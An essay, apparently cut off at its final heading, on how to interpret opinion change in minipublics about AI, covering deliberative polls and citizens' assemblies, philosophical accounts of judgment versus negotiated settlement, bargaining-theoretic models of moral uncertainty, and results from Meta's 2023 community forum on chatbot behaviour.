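# Opinion Change in Minipublics on AI: Better Moral Judgment or Negotiated Settlement

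## What minipublics are and how they came to discuss AI

A minipublic is a group of ordinary people who learn about an issue and discuss it. Organisers pick them, at least partly by lot, to resemble a larger population. Governments have convened minipublics on abortion law, climate policy and nuclear power. In the past few years, companies, universities and public bodies have convened them on artificial intelligence, asking, for instance, how a chatbot should treat its users or how a county office can use AI without losing public oversight. Many participants answer differently at the end than at the start. People disagree about what those changes show, and much of the disagreement depends on what the organisers asked the participants to do.

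Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, traces the idea of minipublics to Athens in the fourth century BC, after the Athenians had learned in the Peloponnesian War how easily an orator could talk a crowd into disaster. A Council of 500, drawn by lot, decided which proposals the mass Assembly could consider. Another body drawn by lot, the nomothetai, spent a day hearing the arguments for and against a proposal before it could become law.

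The modern revival of minipublics began with Ned Crosby's citizens' jury in the United States in 1971. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988, and British Columbia convened the first citizens' assembly, on electoral reform, in 2004. These dates come from Česnulaitytė's chapter *Models of representative deliberative processes* in a 2020 OECD report. For the report, the OECD collected 289 cases from 1986 to October 2019. It included only processes commissioned by a public authority, which excluded most deliberative polls and would exclude any forum on AI convened by a company.

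### Choosing and preparing the participants

Many assemblies choose their members through a two-stage draw that Canadian organisers named the civic lottery. Organisers first post letters, typically 10,000 to 20,000, to a random sample of the population. They then draw a panel at random from the people who say they are willing to take part. This second draw is stratified, meaning it is constrained so that the panel's mix of ages, sexes, regions and so on matches the population's.

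A great many panels would usually satisfy the constraints, so a selection algorithm assigns a probability to each acceptable panel, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains. A volunteer's chance of serving is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include that volunteer. A designer can therefore adjust the probabilities to make volunteers' chances as equal as the constraints allow. At least 40 citizens' assemblies have used one such algorithm, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026).

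Stratification corrects only for traits that the organisers measure. If people who like technology answer the invitation letter more often than people who dislike it, a panel with the right mix of ages and sexes will still like technology more than the public does. Deliberative pollsters partly address this by interviewing a random sample about the issue before inviting those same people, so they also know the opinions of those who stay at home. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) made this comparison for earlier polls and found that the people who came were older, better educated and more knowledgeable about the topic, but only slightly. Fishkin therefore asks that a sample resemble the population in attitudes as well as demographics. He also wants it to be large enough for statistical analysis. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size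 and hardly at all on the population's, so a few hundred people can represent a country about as well as a town.

Before they meet, participants in a deliberative poll receive briefing materials that give the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board with members from different sides of the issue typically checks the materials for balance and accuracy. At the event, participants alternate between small groups and plenary sessions. Organisers assign people to the small groups at random, which mixes people who would otherwise rarely talk to each other. A trained moderator keeps the discussion civil, encourages shy participants to speak, restrains talkative ones and makes sure the group discusses every major argument in the briefing. In the plenary sessions, a panel of experts with opposing views answers questions that the groups have written.

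Moderators may not voice opinions, take a show of hands or correct a false statement, according to the Stanford guidelines summarised in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, the video-meeting software used for most of the polls on AI, has no human moderator. It runs a speaking queue, limits how long people can speak at a time and prompts those who have been silent. The expert panel then has to address any errors the groups did not correct.

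### Private answers or a joint text

In a deliberative poll, participants privately answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, and nobody asks the group to agree. Fishkin and Luskin compare the final questionnaire to a "secret ballot". Small groups must agree only on which questions to send to the experts, and they generally choose a question because their members disagree about the answer. Some polls add a control group, whose members answer both questionnaires but do not deliberate, so that analysts can separate the effect of the event from the effect of that month's news. The results are a set of percentages and how they changed between the two questionnaires.

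Members of a citizens' assembly begin by learning about the issue and hearing from experts, interest groups and people whom it affects. They can usually ask for further witnesses if they think something is missing. They then weigh options against each other, draft written recommendations together and vote on them, most often by majority. A minority report often records the views that lost. The assemblies in the OECD's collection met for 18.8 days on average, spread over most of a year, compared with 1.6 days for a deliberative poll.

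Only the assembly asks its members to agree on recommendations, which makes a change of position there harder to interpret. Suppose a member wants a complete ban on some use of AI, but most of the others don't. She may vote for a licensing scheme because it is the strictest rule that can pass. Her vote shows that she can accept licensing, but not necessarily that she now thinks it is right. In a deliberative poll she would gain nothing by changing her answer, because she could tick "ban" again on the final questionnaire without causing any recommendation to fail.

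Fishkin and Luskin draw a similar distinction between legislators and citizens. They write that when legislators change position, it is often because negotiation has altered a bill's details or context, while ordinary citizens do not cast votes worth bargaining over and have no need to posture. Bargaining is therefore unlikely to explain a change in a citizen's private answer. Many other explanations remain possible, and some, such as a wish to fit in, have little to do with better judgment.

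Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies differ in what their members have to do, but this doesn't determine how much power the result has. In 2017 the South Korean government left the decision about two half-built nuclear reactors to a deliberative poll. Participants didn't have to reach an agreement with one another. They favoured resuming construction by 59.5 to 40.5 per cent, and the government took the tally as the decision and resumed it. Members of many citizens' assemblies draft proposals and vote on them, but the results are only advisory.

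The names of minipublics don't reliably indicate their format. Kyi and colleagues describe minipublics as producing joint recommendations, although they include deliberative polls, which don't produce them. Česnulaitytė reclassified five processes that had called themselves citizens' assemblies as citizens' juries, a shorter and smaller format, and she would probably do the same with some of the assemblies on AI. Whether members had to produce a joint text and vote on it matters more for interpreting a change of opinion than the process's length or label.

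### What Fishkin claims for the poll

Fishkin bases the case for deliberative polling on a "hypothetical inference" that participants' final answers are "the conclusions the population would come to" if it could consider the issue in depth under good conditions. This requires a sample that resembles the population. It also requires sound information, arguments on each side and a discussion that a dominant few do not distort.

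In Texas, for example, Fishkin and his collaborators ran eight deliberative polls on how to supply electricity, starting in 1996. The share of participants willing to pay a little more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. If the inference holds, about 84 per cent of all customers in those service areas would have been willing to pay more if they had spent a weekend on the subject. The state's utility commission and legislature drew on the results in decisions that, according to Fishkin, moved Texas from last to first among the states in wind power.

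This claim is about what people would think, not whether they would be right. Texans could study the question under excellent conditions and still be wrong about what they owe to later generations, or to poorer neighbours who have to pay the same bills. Fishkin's criteria for a good poll cover the sample, the balance of arguments, gains in knowledge, freedom from distortion, and whether participants have identifiable reasons for their final views, but not whether their conclusions are correct. His list also includes opinion change, though he says in a footnote that it is not a criterion of success. He makes the practical point that if opinions rarely changed, there would be little reason to add such an elaborate procedure to an ordinary survey.

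Fishkin and Luskin define deliberation as weighing competing considerations through discussion that is informed, balanced, conscientious, substantive and comprehensive. They call these standards strictly procedural. A participant can meet them without accepting any particular moral premise.

Still, the two want the results to count as more than a forecast. They compare the poll to John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will occupy, and they say that the poll likewise has "some recommending force" for policymakers and, conditionally, for the public. They also describe participants as realising that their first positions "were not where they really wanted to be". This is a claim of improvement by the participants' own standards, and a view someone really wanted to hold can still be mistaken.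 The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* states the inference more flatly than Fishkin does, saying that the changes "represent the conclusions the public would reach" with better information and more engagement. It would take a separate argument to get from what an informed public would conclude to what everyone ought to conclude, though a hurried reader could easily miss the difference.

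### How AI became a subject

Meta, which owns Facebook, brought minipublics to AI after using them for other topics. From February to April 2022 it held a pilot on misleading climate content. Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* reported that Meta had hired a policy consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), to run the pilot. BIT organised it as three online assemblies and hoped that such methods would let users "discuss, negotiate and reach collective views". In December 2022 Meta worked with Stanford on its next forum, a deliberative poll about bullying and harassment in the metaverse (Meta's virtual-reality spaces). Meta had therefore already moved from seeking joint conclusions to collecting private answers when it turned to AI in October 2023.

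The table lists the main events in chronological order. The dates for Meta's forums on AI come from Meta itself, and the dates for the other polls come from Gelauff and colleagues.

| Date | Convenor | Place | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Meta, with Stanford | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | Deliberative poll |
| March 2024 | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | Taiwan | Deliberative poll |
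| October 2024 | Meta, with Stanford | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | Deliberative poll |
| 2025 | AI Center of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne | French-speaking Switzerland | Citizens' assembly |
| November 2025 | Stanford, with several companies | India, United States | Deliberative poll |
| Spring 2026 | Snohomish County | Washington State | Citizens' assembly |

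The November 2025 poll was the first to involve a group of companies. It was about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as purchases on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* named Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as participants, and the lab later announced that DoorDash and Microsoft had joined.

The assemblies have had a different set of convenors. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the Swiss assembly as part of the centre's mission to support public debate. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the Snohomish County government wanted guidelines for its own use of AI. A German assembly on AI and digital technology in care had eight meeting days scheduled between 17 April and 23 June 2026, according to *Citizens' assembly on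 public services with AI*.

AI suits deliberative polling in one respect. The Stanford lab recommends the method for issues on which the public has little information or has not faced the trade-offs, and in 2023 few people had a settled opinion about how an AI agent should behave. This lack of settled opinion also makes the results harder to interpret. Fishkin and Luskin point out that respondents to ordinary polls often answer off the top of their heads, having barely thought about the question. They also mention that voting intentions hardly moved in a Danish poll held before the 2000 referendum on joining the euro, presumably because the Danes had been through six earlier referendums on European matters and knew the arguments. On a new subject like AI, some apparent changes of opinion may be people forming an opinion for the first time.

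Thousands of people have now answered questions about AI before and after deliberating, and many changed their answers. A participant who changed her answer may see more clearly what is right. She may instead have found terms she can accept alongside people who still think she is wrong, or she may have changed it for reasons that give no one else cause to do the same. The question is which of these we can justifiably infer from the change, and on what evidence.

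## Two ways to read a changed opinion

Suppose Ruth joins a minipublic on AI agents. At the start, she thinks an agent should always ask before it spends its user's money. At the end, she says it only needs to ask when a purchase costs more than some limit.

On the judgment reading, Ruth has moved closer to a correct or better justified moral view. Saying that she is closer requires what philosophers call a procedure-independent standard, which is a measure of whether an answer is right that does not depend on how anyone reached it. The philosopher David Estlund explains in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) that the standard has to be independent only of the actual procedure that produced the answer. What people would agree on after ideal deliberation could therefore serve as a standard for a real weekend of discussion. Someone who doubts that moral facts exist apart from such an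 ideal agreement can still hold the judgment reading, though philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers of any kind.

On the settlement reading, the participants still disagree about what is right, but they accept an arrangement whose terms are fair. If Ruth now believes that a spending limit is the right rule, she has not reached a settlement with the limit's other supporters, because she agrees with them.

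One group can contain both sorts of people. For example, thirty of a hundred participants might come to believe in the limit while forty others accept it as a tolerable second best. Neither reading would then describe the whole group, and a single figure for the rise in support would not show the division. Both readings can also be false, since Ruth may have copied the most confident person at her table.

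### Four changes behind one answer

Ruth might have corrected a factual belief. If she learns that her bank refunds mistaken purchases, small purchases may now look harmless to her, even though she still holds the moral premise that people shouldn't lose money through decisions they never made. Whether her new verdict is better depends on that premise as well as the fact. If Ruth cared only about her own money and learned that shops rather than customers bear the cost of disputed payments, she might decide that an agent can spend freely. She would be better informed but no closer to a defensible moral view.

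Ruth might instead have revised a moral belief. Another participant has a tremor that makes every confirmation screen a struggle. Ruth already knew that some people have this trouble, but she had thought of it as a problem for designers. Now, though she has learned no new fact about AI agents, she counts it as a reason against making everyone confirm everything.

Or Ruth may have accepted a compromise, like the assembly member who votes for licensing because a ban can't pass. In that case, she still believes an agent should always ask, but would rather have a limit than no rule.

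In another case, Ruth votes against the limit, loses, and still thinks that everyone had a proper hearing and that the vote was fair. If a questionnaire asks whether she supports the result, she may say yes even though she approves only of the procedure.

Ruth could answer yes to "Do you support a spending limit?" in all four cases. The judgment reading fits her revised moral belief if the revision was an improvement, and her corrected factual belief if her moral premise was already sound. The settlement reading fits her compromise if the terms were fair. Neither reading fits her approval of the procedure, because she has not been persuaded that the limit is right or agreed to it as a bargain.

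### Unfair settlements and fair defeats

People can accept unfair terms. Suppose a company tells its minipublic that, if the members fail to agree, the default outcome will be the launch of an agent with no spending limit. Ruth and her allies might then accept a limit of 5,000 dollars, because having no limit would be worse. No one prefers the default to this agreement. But by choosing the default, the company decided how much Ruth's side would have to give up.

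A fair procedure can also end without a settlement. South Korea's poll on its nuclear reactors ended in a tally. A tally can be fair to the minority even though it includes no terms for them to accept or refuse.

Estlund argues that flipping a coin between two disputed options treats everyone equally: "Nothing could be fairer." Yet hardly anyone would feel obliged to obey a law that the government had picked by coin flip, or would think the government entitled to enforce it. Estlund concludes that fairness alone gives democratic decisions little of their moral force. Letting people talk first doesn't help much, because choosing at random among all the options that still have some support after a good discussion would be just as fair as a vote. He thinks that if we prefer the vote, it is partly because we expect it to do better than chance at finding a good answer.

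### Positions that combine judgment and settlement

Estlund calls his own position epistemic proceduralism, where "epistemic" refers to a procedure's tendency to find right answers. He holds that a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure that can be shown, in terms all reasonable citizens could accept, to find right answers better than chance and better than the alternatives. Such a decision can bind people even when it is wrong.

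Estlund's model, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), is the jury trial. A jailer who privately believes that a prisoner is innocent may not free him, and a vigilante may not punish someone whom a jury has acquitted. Within limits, the verdict binds both of them even if the jury got it wrong, partly because testimony, cross-examination and joint deliberation give trials some ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. If juries decided by coin toss, the jailer would have little reason to respect their verdicts. A verdict that binds people in this way has authority, which Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, defines as the power to require or forbid actions and so create duties.

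Correctness thus matters to Estlund, as it does on the judgment reading, but he doesn't expect the minority to change its mind. He contrasts his position with that of Rousseau, who thought that a citizen who loses a properly conducted vote should conclude that she was mistaken about what the community ought to do. Estlund objects that this requires her to surrender her moral judgment.

Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, to show what is wrong with surrendering your moral judgment. You have good evidence that 999 of the statements are true. You cut the deck and find the statement that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. You had no firm opinion on this before. Estlund thinks you could sensibly grant that the statement is almost certainly true and still not accept it, because assisted suicide doesn't yet seem permissible to you.

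The example is open to doubt, because someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of a moral claim seems to have accepted it in the sense that matters for deciding what to do, even if she can't see why it is true. But Estlund concludes only that we can't expect every reasonable citizen to move from "this is very probably right" to "I judge it to be right".

If Estlund is correct, an outvoted member of a minipublic could have a duty to comply with the result but no reason to change her answer. A large shift towards the majority would not show that the procedure had worked. If people shifted because they had seen the tally, they would be deferring in the way he objects to. Estlund is writing about states in which every adult may take part, which leaves open who could authorise a few hundred people to decide for everyone else.

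In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Fabienne Peter objects that accounts like Estlund's give correctness so much weight that they can't properly explain how diverse viewpoints might be productive. If we judge a minipublic's results only by correctness, any disagreement that remains at the end looks like a sign that some participants have failed.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, John Rawls (1987) assumes that citizens of free societies will always hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. He distinguishes two ways they might still support the same institutions. In a modus vivendi, each group supports the arrangement because it currently serves the group's interests. Such an arrangement depends on a "fortuitous conjunction of contingencies" and may collapse when circumstances change. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing doctrines affirm the same conception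 of justice on moral grounds.

Two members of Ruth's group could accept a spending limit in these two ways. One accepts it as a truce and intends to push for complete freedom as soon as his side has a majority. The other thinks a rule for everybody's agents should respect people's control over their money as well as their freedom to delegate, and that a limit does this fairly. She may still think a wise person would insist on being asked every time. Both have compromised, but only she would have a moral reason to keep to the limit if her side grew stronger.

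An overlapping consensus is therefore a settlement that each party also judges to be just. It still falls short of the judgment reading, because Rawls doesn't infer that the shared conception is true from the fact that people converge on it. He wants premises that citizens recognise as true, or "as reasonable for the purpose of reaching a working agreement". The comparison with Ruth's group is also only an analogy, because Rawls is concerned with a democracy's constitution and main institutions, and a payment setting is a much smaller matter.

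Warren, Mansbridge and colleagues focus more on how people talk on the way to an agreement. They describe procedures ranging from pure deliberation, where people may change their minds on grounds of principle, to pure bargaining, where people conceal information and use whatever power they have. Deliberative negotiation falls between the two, where the parties are open with each other, justify their demands and look for fair terms. They may discover possibilities that none of them had thought of. In Mary Parker Follett's example, one reader in a library wants the window shut because of the draught and another wants fresh air, so they open a window in the next room. More often, each party gives way on what matters less to it in return for what matters more, or everyone gives up something of value.

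Letting each user choose how often her own agent asks for confirmation might be the equivalent of the window in the next room. Whether that ends the argument depends on what the participants disagree about. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, observes that most theorists of collective decisions treat preferences as desires or tastes, while some treat them as beliefs about which option is better for the group. A personal setting gives Ruth everything she wants if she merely likes to see confirmation screens, but it doesn't address her objection if she believes that companies shouldn't release agents that can empty a person's account.

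In *Deliberative and Non-Deliberative Negotiations*, Mansbridge defines a deliberative negotiation as one without coercive power, an ideal that real negotiations can approach but never fully reach. Under this ideal, people can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it, and they can bargain cooperatively over who gets what. The company that threatened to launch a free-spending agent would violate the ideal even if the conversation at every table was open and polite. Participants who didn't know that the company had chosen the default might still call their compromise fair. Warren and colleagues define a fair compromise as one that all sides perceive as fair, so their definition can't rule this case out.

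### Credences and bargaining weights

The two readings can support the same rule at first and different rules when circumstances change. In an invented example, a company must choose one of three rules for its AI agent. Sixty per cent of participants hold view 1, which puts the user's control over spending first. Forty per cent hold view 2, which puts convenience first. The scores show how good each rule is according to each view.

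| Rule | View 1 (60%) | View 2 (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: always ask before paying | 10 | 0 |
| B: act freely | 0 | 10 |
| C: ask above a limit | 7 | 6 |

In a simple vote, A would win, because 60 per cent of participants rank it first.

Suppose the company is instead unsure which view is correct. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask how someone in this position should act. The most popular answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option. You multiply each theory's score for the option by your credence in the theory, meaning your degree of belief from 0 to 1 that it is correct, and add up the results. If the company's credences are 0.6 and 0.4, the expected values are:

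- A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4
- C: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6

C wins. It is the best rule according to neither view, but it does well according to both.

Now suppose the company isn't trying to work out who is right and wants terms that both sides can accept. A standard tool is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. For each side, take the rule's score minus the score of the default outcome, which gives the side's gain from agreeing. Raise each gain to the power of that side's bargaining weight, its share of influence over the agreement. Then multiply the results and choose the rule with the highest product:

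(view 1's gain)^0.6 × (view 2's gain)^0.4

If the default is worth 0 to both sides, A and B each have a product of zero, because each leaves one side with no gain. C has a product of 7^0.6 × 6^0.4, or about 6.58, and wins again. Bargaining theorists also allow the parties to agree on a lottery between rules, but no lottery here beats C. C remains the solution for any weight on view 1 between 0.4 and 0.7.

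The formula comes from the theory of bargaining between people. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies it to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the bargainers, and the person's credences in them are the exponents. In one example with the same structure as this one, an option that scores 0.7 on each of two theories beats the top option on either theory, which scores 1 on that theory and 0 on the other, whenever both credences are between 0.3 and 0.7.

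So far it makes no difference whether 0.6 is a credence or a bargaining weight, but it does if the default changes. Suppose that without an agreement the company will let its agents pay freely at any shop the user has bought from before, which is worth 0 to view 1 and 8 to view 2. People who hold view 2 would then do better to refuse rule C, which gives them only 6. Rules A and B also fail to leave both sides better off than the default, since A gives view 2 nothing and B gives view 1 nothing. If the parties can agree on a lottery, the Nash solution is a 70 per cent chance of B and a 30 per cent chance of C. The expected values of A, B and C don't change, because they don't depend on the default. Even as a fourth option, the default would have an expected value of only 3.2.

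Now suppose the default is (0, 0) again and view 1's scores are multiplied by ten, so that A, B and C score 100, 0 and 70. This represents the claim that far more is at stake if view 1 is correct than if view 2 is. The expected value of A is now 60, against 44.4 for C and 4 for B, so the company should always make its agent ask. The bargain is still C, because multiplying all of view 1's gains by ten multiplies every product by 10^0.6 and leaves their order unchanged.

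| Version of the example | Highest expected value | Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, default (0, 0) | C | C |
| Default worth 8 to view 2 | C | C unacceptable to view 2 |
| View 1's scores multiplied by ten | A | C |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think bargaining may have an advantage here because it doesn't need a common unit. Expected choiceworthiness does, so that a point on one theory's scale means as much as a point on the other's, and it is hard to say where such a unit would come from. Bargaining does need a default, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. Moral theories don't literally bargain, so nothing determines their default, and the theorist has to choose one that gives sensible results. When the bargainers are people, the default is what the company, or perhaps a regulator, will do if they don't agree.

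The two methods can also respond differently to how decisions are grouped. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate a fixed sum to homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is equally divided between a utilitarian theory, for which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, for which not killing matters far more. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny should flip a coin for each. If they bargain over both together, each can get its preferred option on the issue it weights more heavily, so she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer either way, as long as both theories treat the issues as separable.

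The outcome of bargaining can depend on how decisions are grouped. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining as a guide for one uncertain person, because the way she groups her decisions is arbitrary. Partly for this reason, they tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the version published in 2024, they call the comparison an open question. The objection is weaker when people really are negotiating, since they may have good reason to link issues. But whoever sets a minipublic's agenda can still affect the settlement. A group that votes on payment rules and privacy rules separately may miss a trade it would have found by drafting them together.

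### Can a share of people serve as a credence?

The example used 0.6 both as a credence and as a bargaining weight, but it is much easier to justify as a weight. If 100 participants bargain as individuals, each with a weight of 0.01, and sixty of them share view 1's scores, their sixty identical factors combine into a single factor with an exponent of 0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the same is true of moral theories, since dividing your credence between two identical copies of a theory doesn't change the bargain. A headcount therefore gives the right weights if each participant should have equal influence, which is a moral premise that most people who organise votes already accept.

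A credence, by contrast, has to belong to a person. In the example, sixty people could be certain of view 1 and forty certain of view 2. The average confidence in view 1 would be 60 per cent, though nobody would hold that credence, and C would be a compromise. The average would be the same if all 100 participants were 60 per cent confident in view 1, but each of them could then do the expected-value calculation alone and favour C without having to compromise with anybody.

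Some writers on moral uncertainty turn credences into something like bargaining weights. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores an approach in which imaginary agents, one for each moral theory, receive shares of a person's resources in proportion to her credences and then bargain. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers the proposal that someone might give 60 per cent of her donations to global health because she has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours it. Both derive shares of resources from a person's credences, whereas a company with poll results would have to derive its own credence from the share of respondents who hold a view.

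The company could try to do so by treating the participants' answers as evidence. Suppose it starts out undecided, knows that exactly one of the two views is correct, and thinks that each of 100 participants independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking it. After a 60–40 split, the odds in favour of view 1 are 1.5^20 to 1, or more than 3,000 to 1, so the company's credence in view 1 should be above 0.999 rather than 0.6. If each participant has only a 50.5 per cent chance of being right, the same split gives a credence of about 0.6. But if 1,000 participants with that chance split 600–400, the credence rises to about 0.98. And if participants are slightly worse than chance, the split is evidence for view 2.

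These figures follow the logic of Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of independent voters, each somewhat better than chance, becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. List warns that the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Discussion could make each participant more reliable but also make their answers less independent. Estlund adds that an outvoted citizen has no more reason to believe that voters are better than chance than to believe that they got this question wrong. A company can use the split to inform its credence only if it has independent reason to think that the participants are reliable. Even then, adopting the 60 per cent as its credence would be a mistake.

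### What an AI developer has to know

Suppose the company adopts C and cites its minipublic as the reason. If it relies on the judgment reading, it is claiming that the participants' answers help to show which rule is right, so it must be able to defend its credences and the way it compares the stakes. If it later concludes that losing control of one's money is ten times as serious, relative to inconvenience, as it had assumed, it should switch to A, even if the participants are still willing to live with C.

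If the company relies on the settlement reading, it is claiming that people with both views accepted C on fair terms. It would then not be justified in switching to A just because it has revised its own estimate of the stakes, since people who hold view 2 agreed to C and would get nothing from A. It must also consider the default, which it largely controls. If it starts letting agents pay freely at familiar shops during the talks, people who hold view 2 may lose their reason to accept C, even though nobody's moral opinion has changed.

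A company that never chooses between these claims can use whichever is convenient. It might appeal to the participants' good judgment when it applies C to millions of users who weren't there, although a rule can be correct without anyone having agreed to it. If someone asks for evidence that C is right, the company might point to the participants' agreement instead, but an agreement among 100 people doesn't show that its terms are correct.

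The choice also affects what the agent should do in cases the participants never discussed. Suppose the limit is 50 dollars and the agent is about to start a subscription that costs 10 dollars a month. If the company believes C is right because it protects people from losses they would notice, the agent can apply that reason and ask before subscribing, since the subscription will cost 120 dollars over a year. If C was a settlement, there may be no shared reason to apply, because people who hold view 1 accepted the limit to stop some purchases and those who hold view 2 accepted it to let others through. They could honestly disagree about whether the subscription exceeds the limit, and the company would need to go back to them for new terms.

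## What changed in the deliberative polls on AI

Meta's first forum on AI took place on 28 and 29 October 2023. In Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, 1,545 people discussed how chatbots should behave, including whether a chatbot may draw on a user's earlier conversations and whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with one. Another 1,108 people served as controls. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) gives average ratings for both groups before and after the event. Participants met only with others from their own country and spoke their own language, so the forum was in effect four separate polls on the same questions.

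### Who came and what they learned

YouGov, a polling firm, interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels in the four countries. People sign up for these panels themselves, so the pool was not a random sample. About a third of those interviewed, 5,476, said they would be interested in taking part. YouGov assigned 3,974 of these to the forum and 1,502 to the control group. Of the people it invited, 38.9 per cent took part, ranging from 31.7 per cent in Brazil to 44.0 per cent in Spain. Controls only had to fill in a second questionnaire, and 73.8 per cent of them did. YouGov then weighted the answers so that each group matched its country's population in age, gender and education.

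The questionnaires included five factual questions, which participants could answer from the briefing materials. In every country, the largest gain was on what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or produce false or nonsensical output. Correct answers rose from 39.5 to 60.0 per cent in Germany, from 29.1 to 45.5 in Spain, from 34.0 to 49.6 in the United States and from 25.3 to 32.7 in Brazil. Brazilian participants did slightly worse at the end than at the start on how chatbots work. At the end of the weekend, only 24.4 per cent of American participants and 21.2 per cent of Spanish participants knew what kind of data large language models train on.

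These participants were better informed than before, but many were still not well informed. Chang and colleagues also noticed that, on questions with a single correct answer, knowledge rose where "don't know" answers fell. They take this to suggest that participants were learning new things more than giving up false beliefs.

The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose in every country, by between 7 and 12 percentage points. The share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States, from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent in Spain, and by 4 to 5 points in Brazil and Germany.

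### Ratings before and after

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table shows the percentage in favour of seven proposals before and after the weekend, not adjusted for the control group.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
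| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
| Be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27.2 → 23.6 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 23.4 → 18.7 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
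| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| Draw on international organisations' perspectives, even against local ones | 70.0 → 62.4 | 64.5 → 62.7 | 47.1 → 55.1 | 52.0 → 54.8 |

Participants cared a great deal about whether users were informed. In all four countries, large majorities ended up supporting the open use of past conversations, while support for using them secretly fell. Most participants also accepted humanlike chatbots as long as the user was informed.

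Participants had to choose how often a chatbot should remind people that it is a bot. After deliberation, the share who wanted a reminder with every answer fell from 33.6 to 19 per cent in the United States and from 21.6 to 6 per cent in Spain. Support grew for occasional reminders and for a single notice at registration.

Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could support two that were in tension. By the end, 77.8 per cent of German participants favoured training chatbots to avoid romance, and 37.2 per cent favoured letting informed users do as they like, including romance. These figures add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent supported both. Some may have wanted a platonic default that users can switch off. Others may not have noticed the tension. A company that quoted only one of the figures would misrepresent what the group wanted.

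### Opinions that replaced "don't know"

Support for a proposal can rise even if nobody who had an opinion changes it. Before the weekend, 63.2 per cent of German participants agreed that chatbots meant for information should give predictable answers rather than edgy ones, and 14.1 per cent didn't know. Afterwards, 75.0 per cent agreed and 2.7 per cent didn't know. The 11.8-point rise in agreement nearly matched the 11.4-point fall in "don't know", while disagreement and middle responses barely changed. The simplest explanation for these totals is that undecided people came to agree and almost everyone else kept their opinion.

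American support for keeping chatbots with an entertaining personality to their intended role rose from 42.7 to 58.3 per cent over the weekend, one of the largest increases in the forum. Much of this rise may have come from people who had been undecided rather than from opponents who changed their minds. "Don't know" answers fell from 23.5 to 12.9 per cent, while opposition fell by only 2.7 points.

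The share of Americans who favoured using past conversations without telling the user fell by 9.7 points. Undecided people forming an opinion cannot explain that fall, so some supporters must have reversed or softened theirs. Opposition rose by 16.1 points, more than the loss of supporters can account for, so many of the new opponents had probably started out undecided.

Chang and colleagues sometimes treat a change in the totals as the number of people who changed their minds. The share of Spanish participants who wanted chatbots to be humanlike rose from 37.7 to 53.7 per cent, and the paper concludes that 16 per cent of them changed their minds. But the totals show only that opposition fell by 7.9 points, about half that figure. "Don't know" answers fell by 5.7 points and answers in the middle by 2.4. More people may have switched sides, with moves in opposite directions cancelling out.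 To find out, analysts would need a table that sorts each participant's final answer by their first.

Average ratings can also change without anyone revising their rating. If eight people rate a proposal 5 and two say they don't know, the average among those with an opinion is 5. If the two later choose 10 and the other eight stay at 5, the average rises to 6. An analyst can avoid this by including only people who gave a rating both times, but that leaves out everyone who formed an opinion during the event.

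### Subtracting the control group's change

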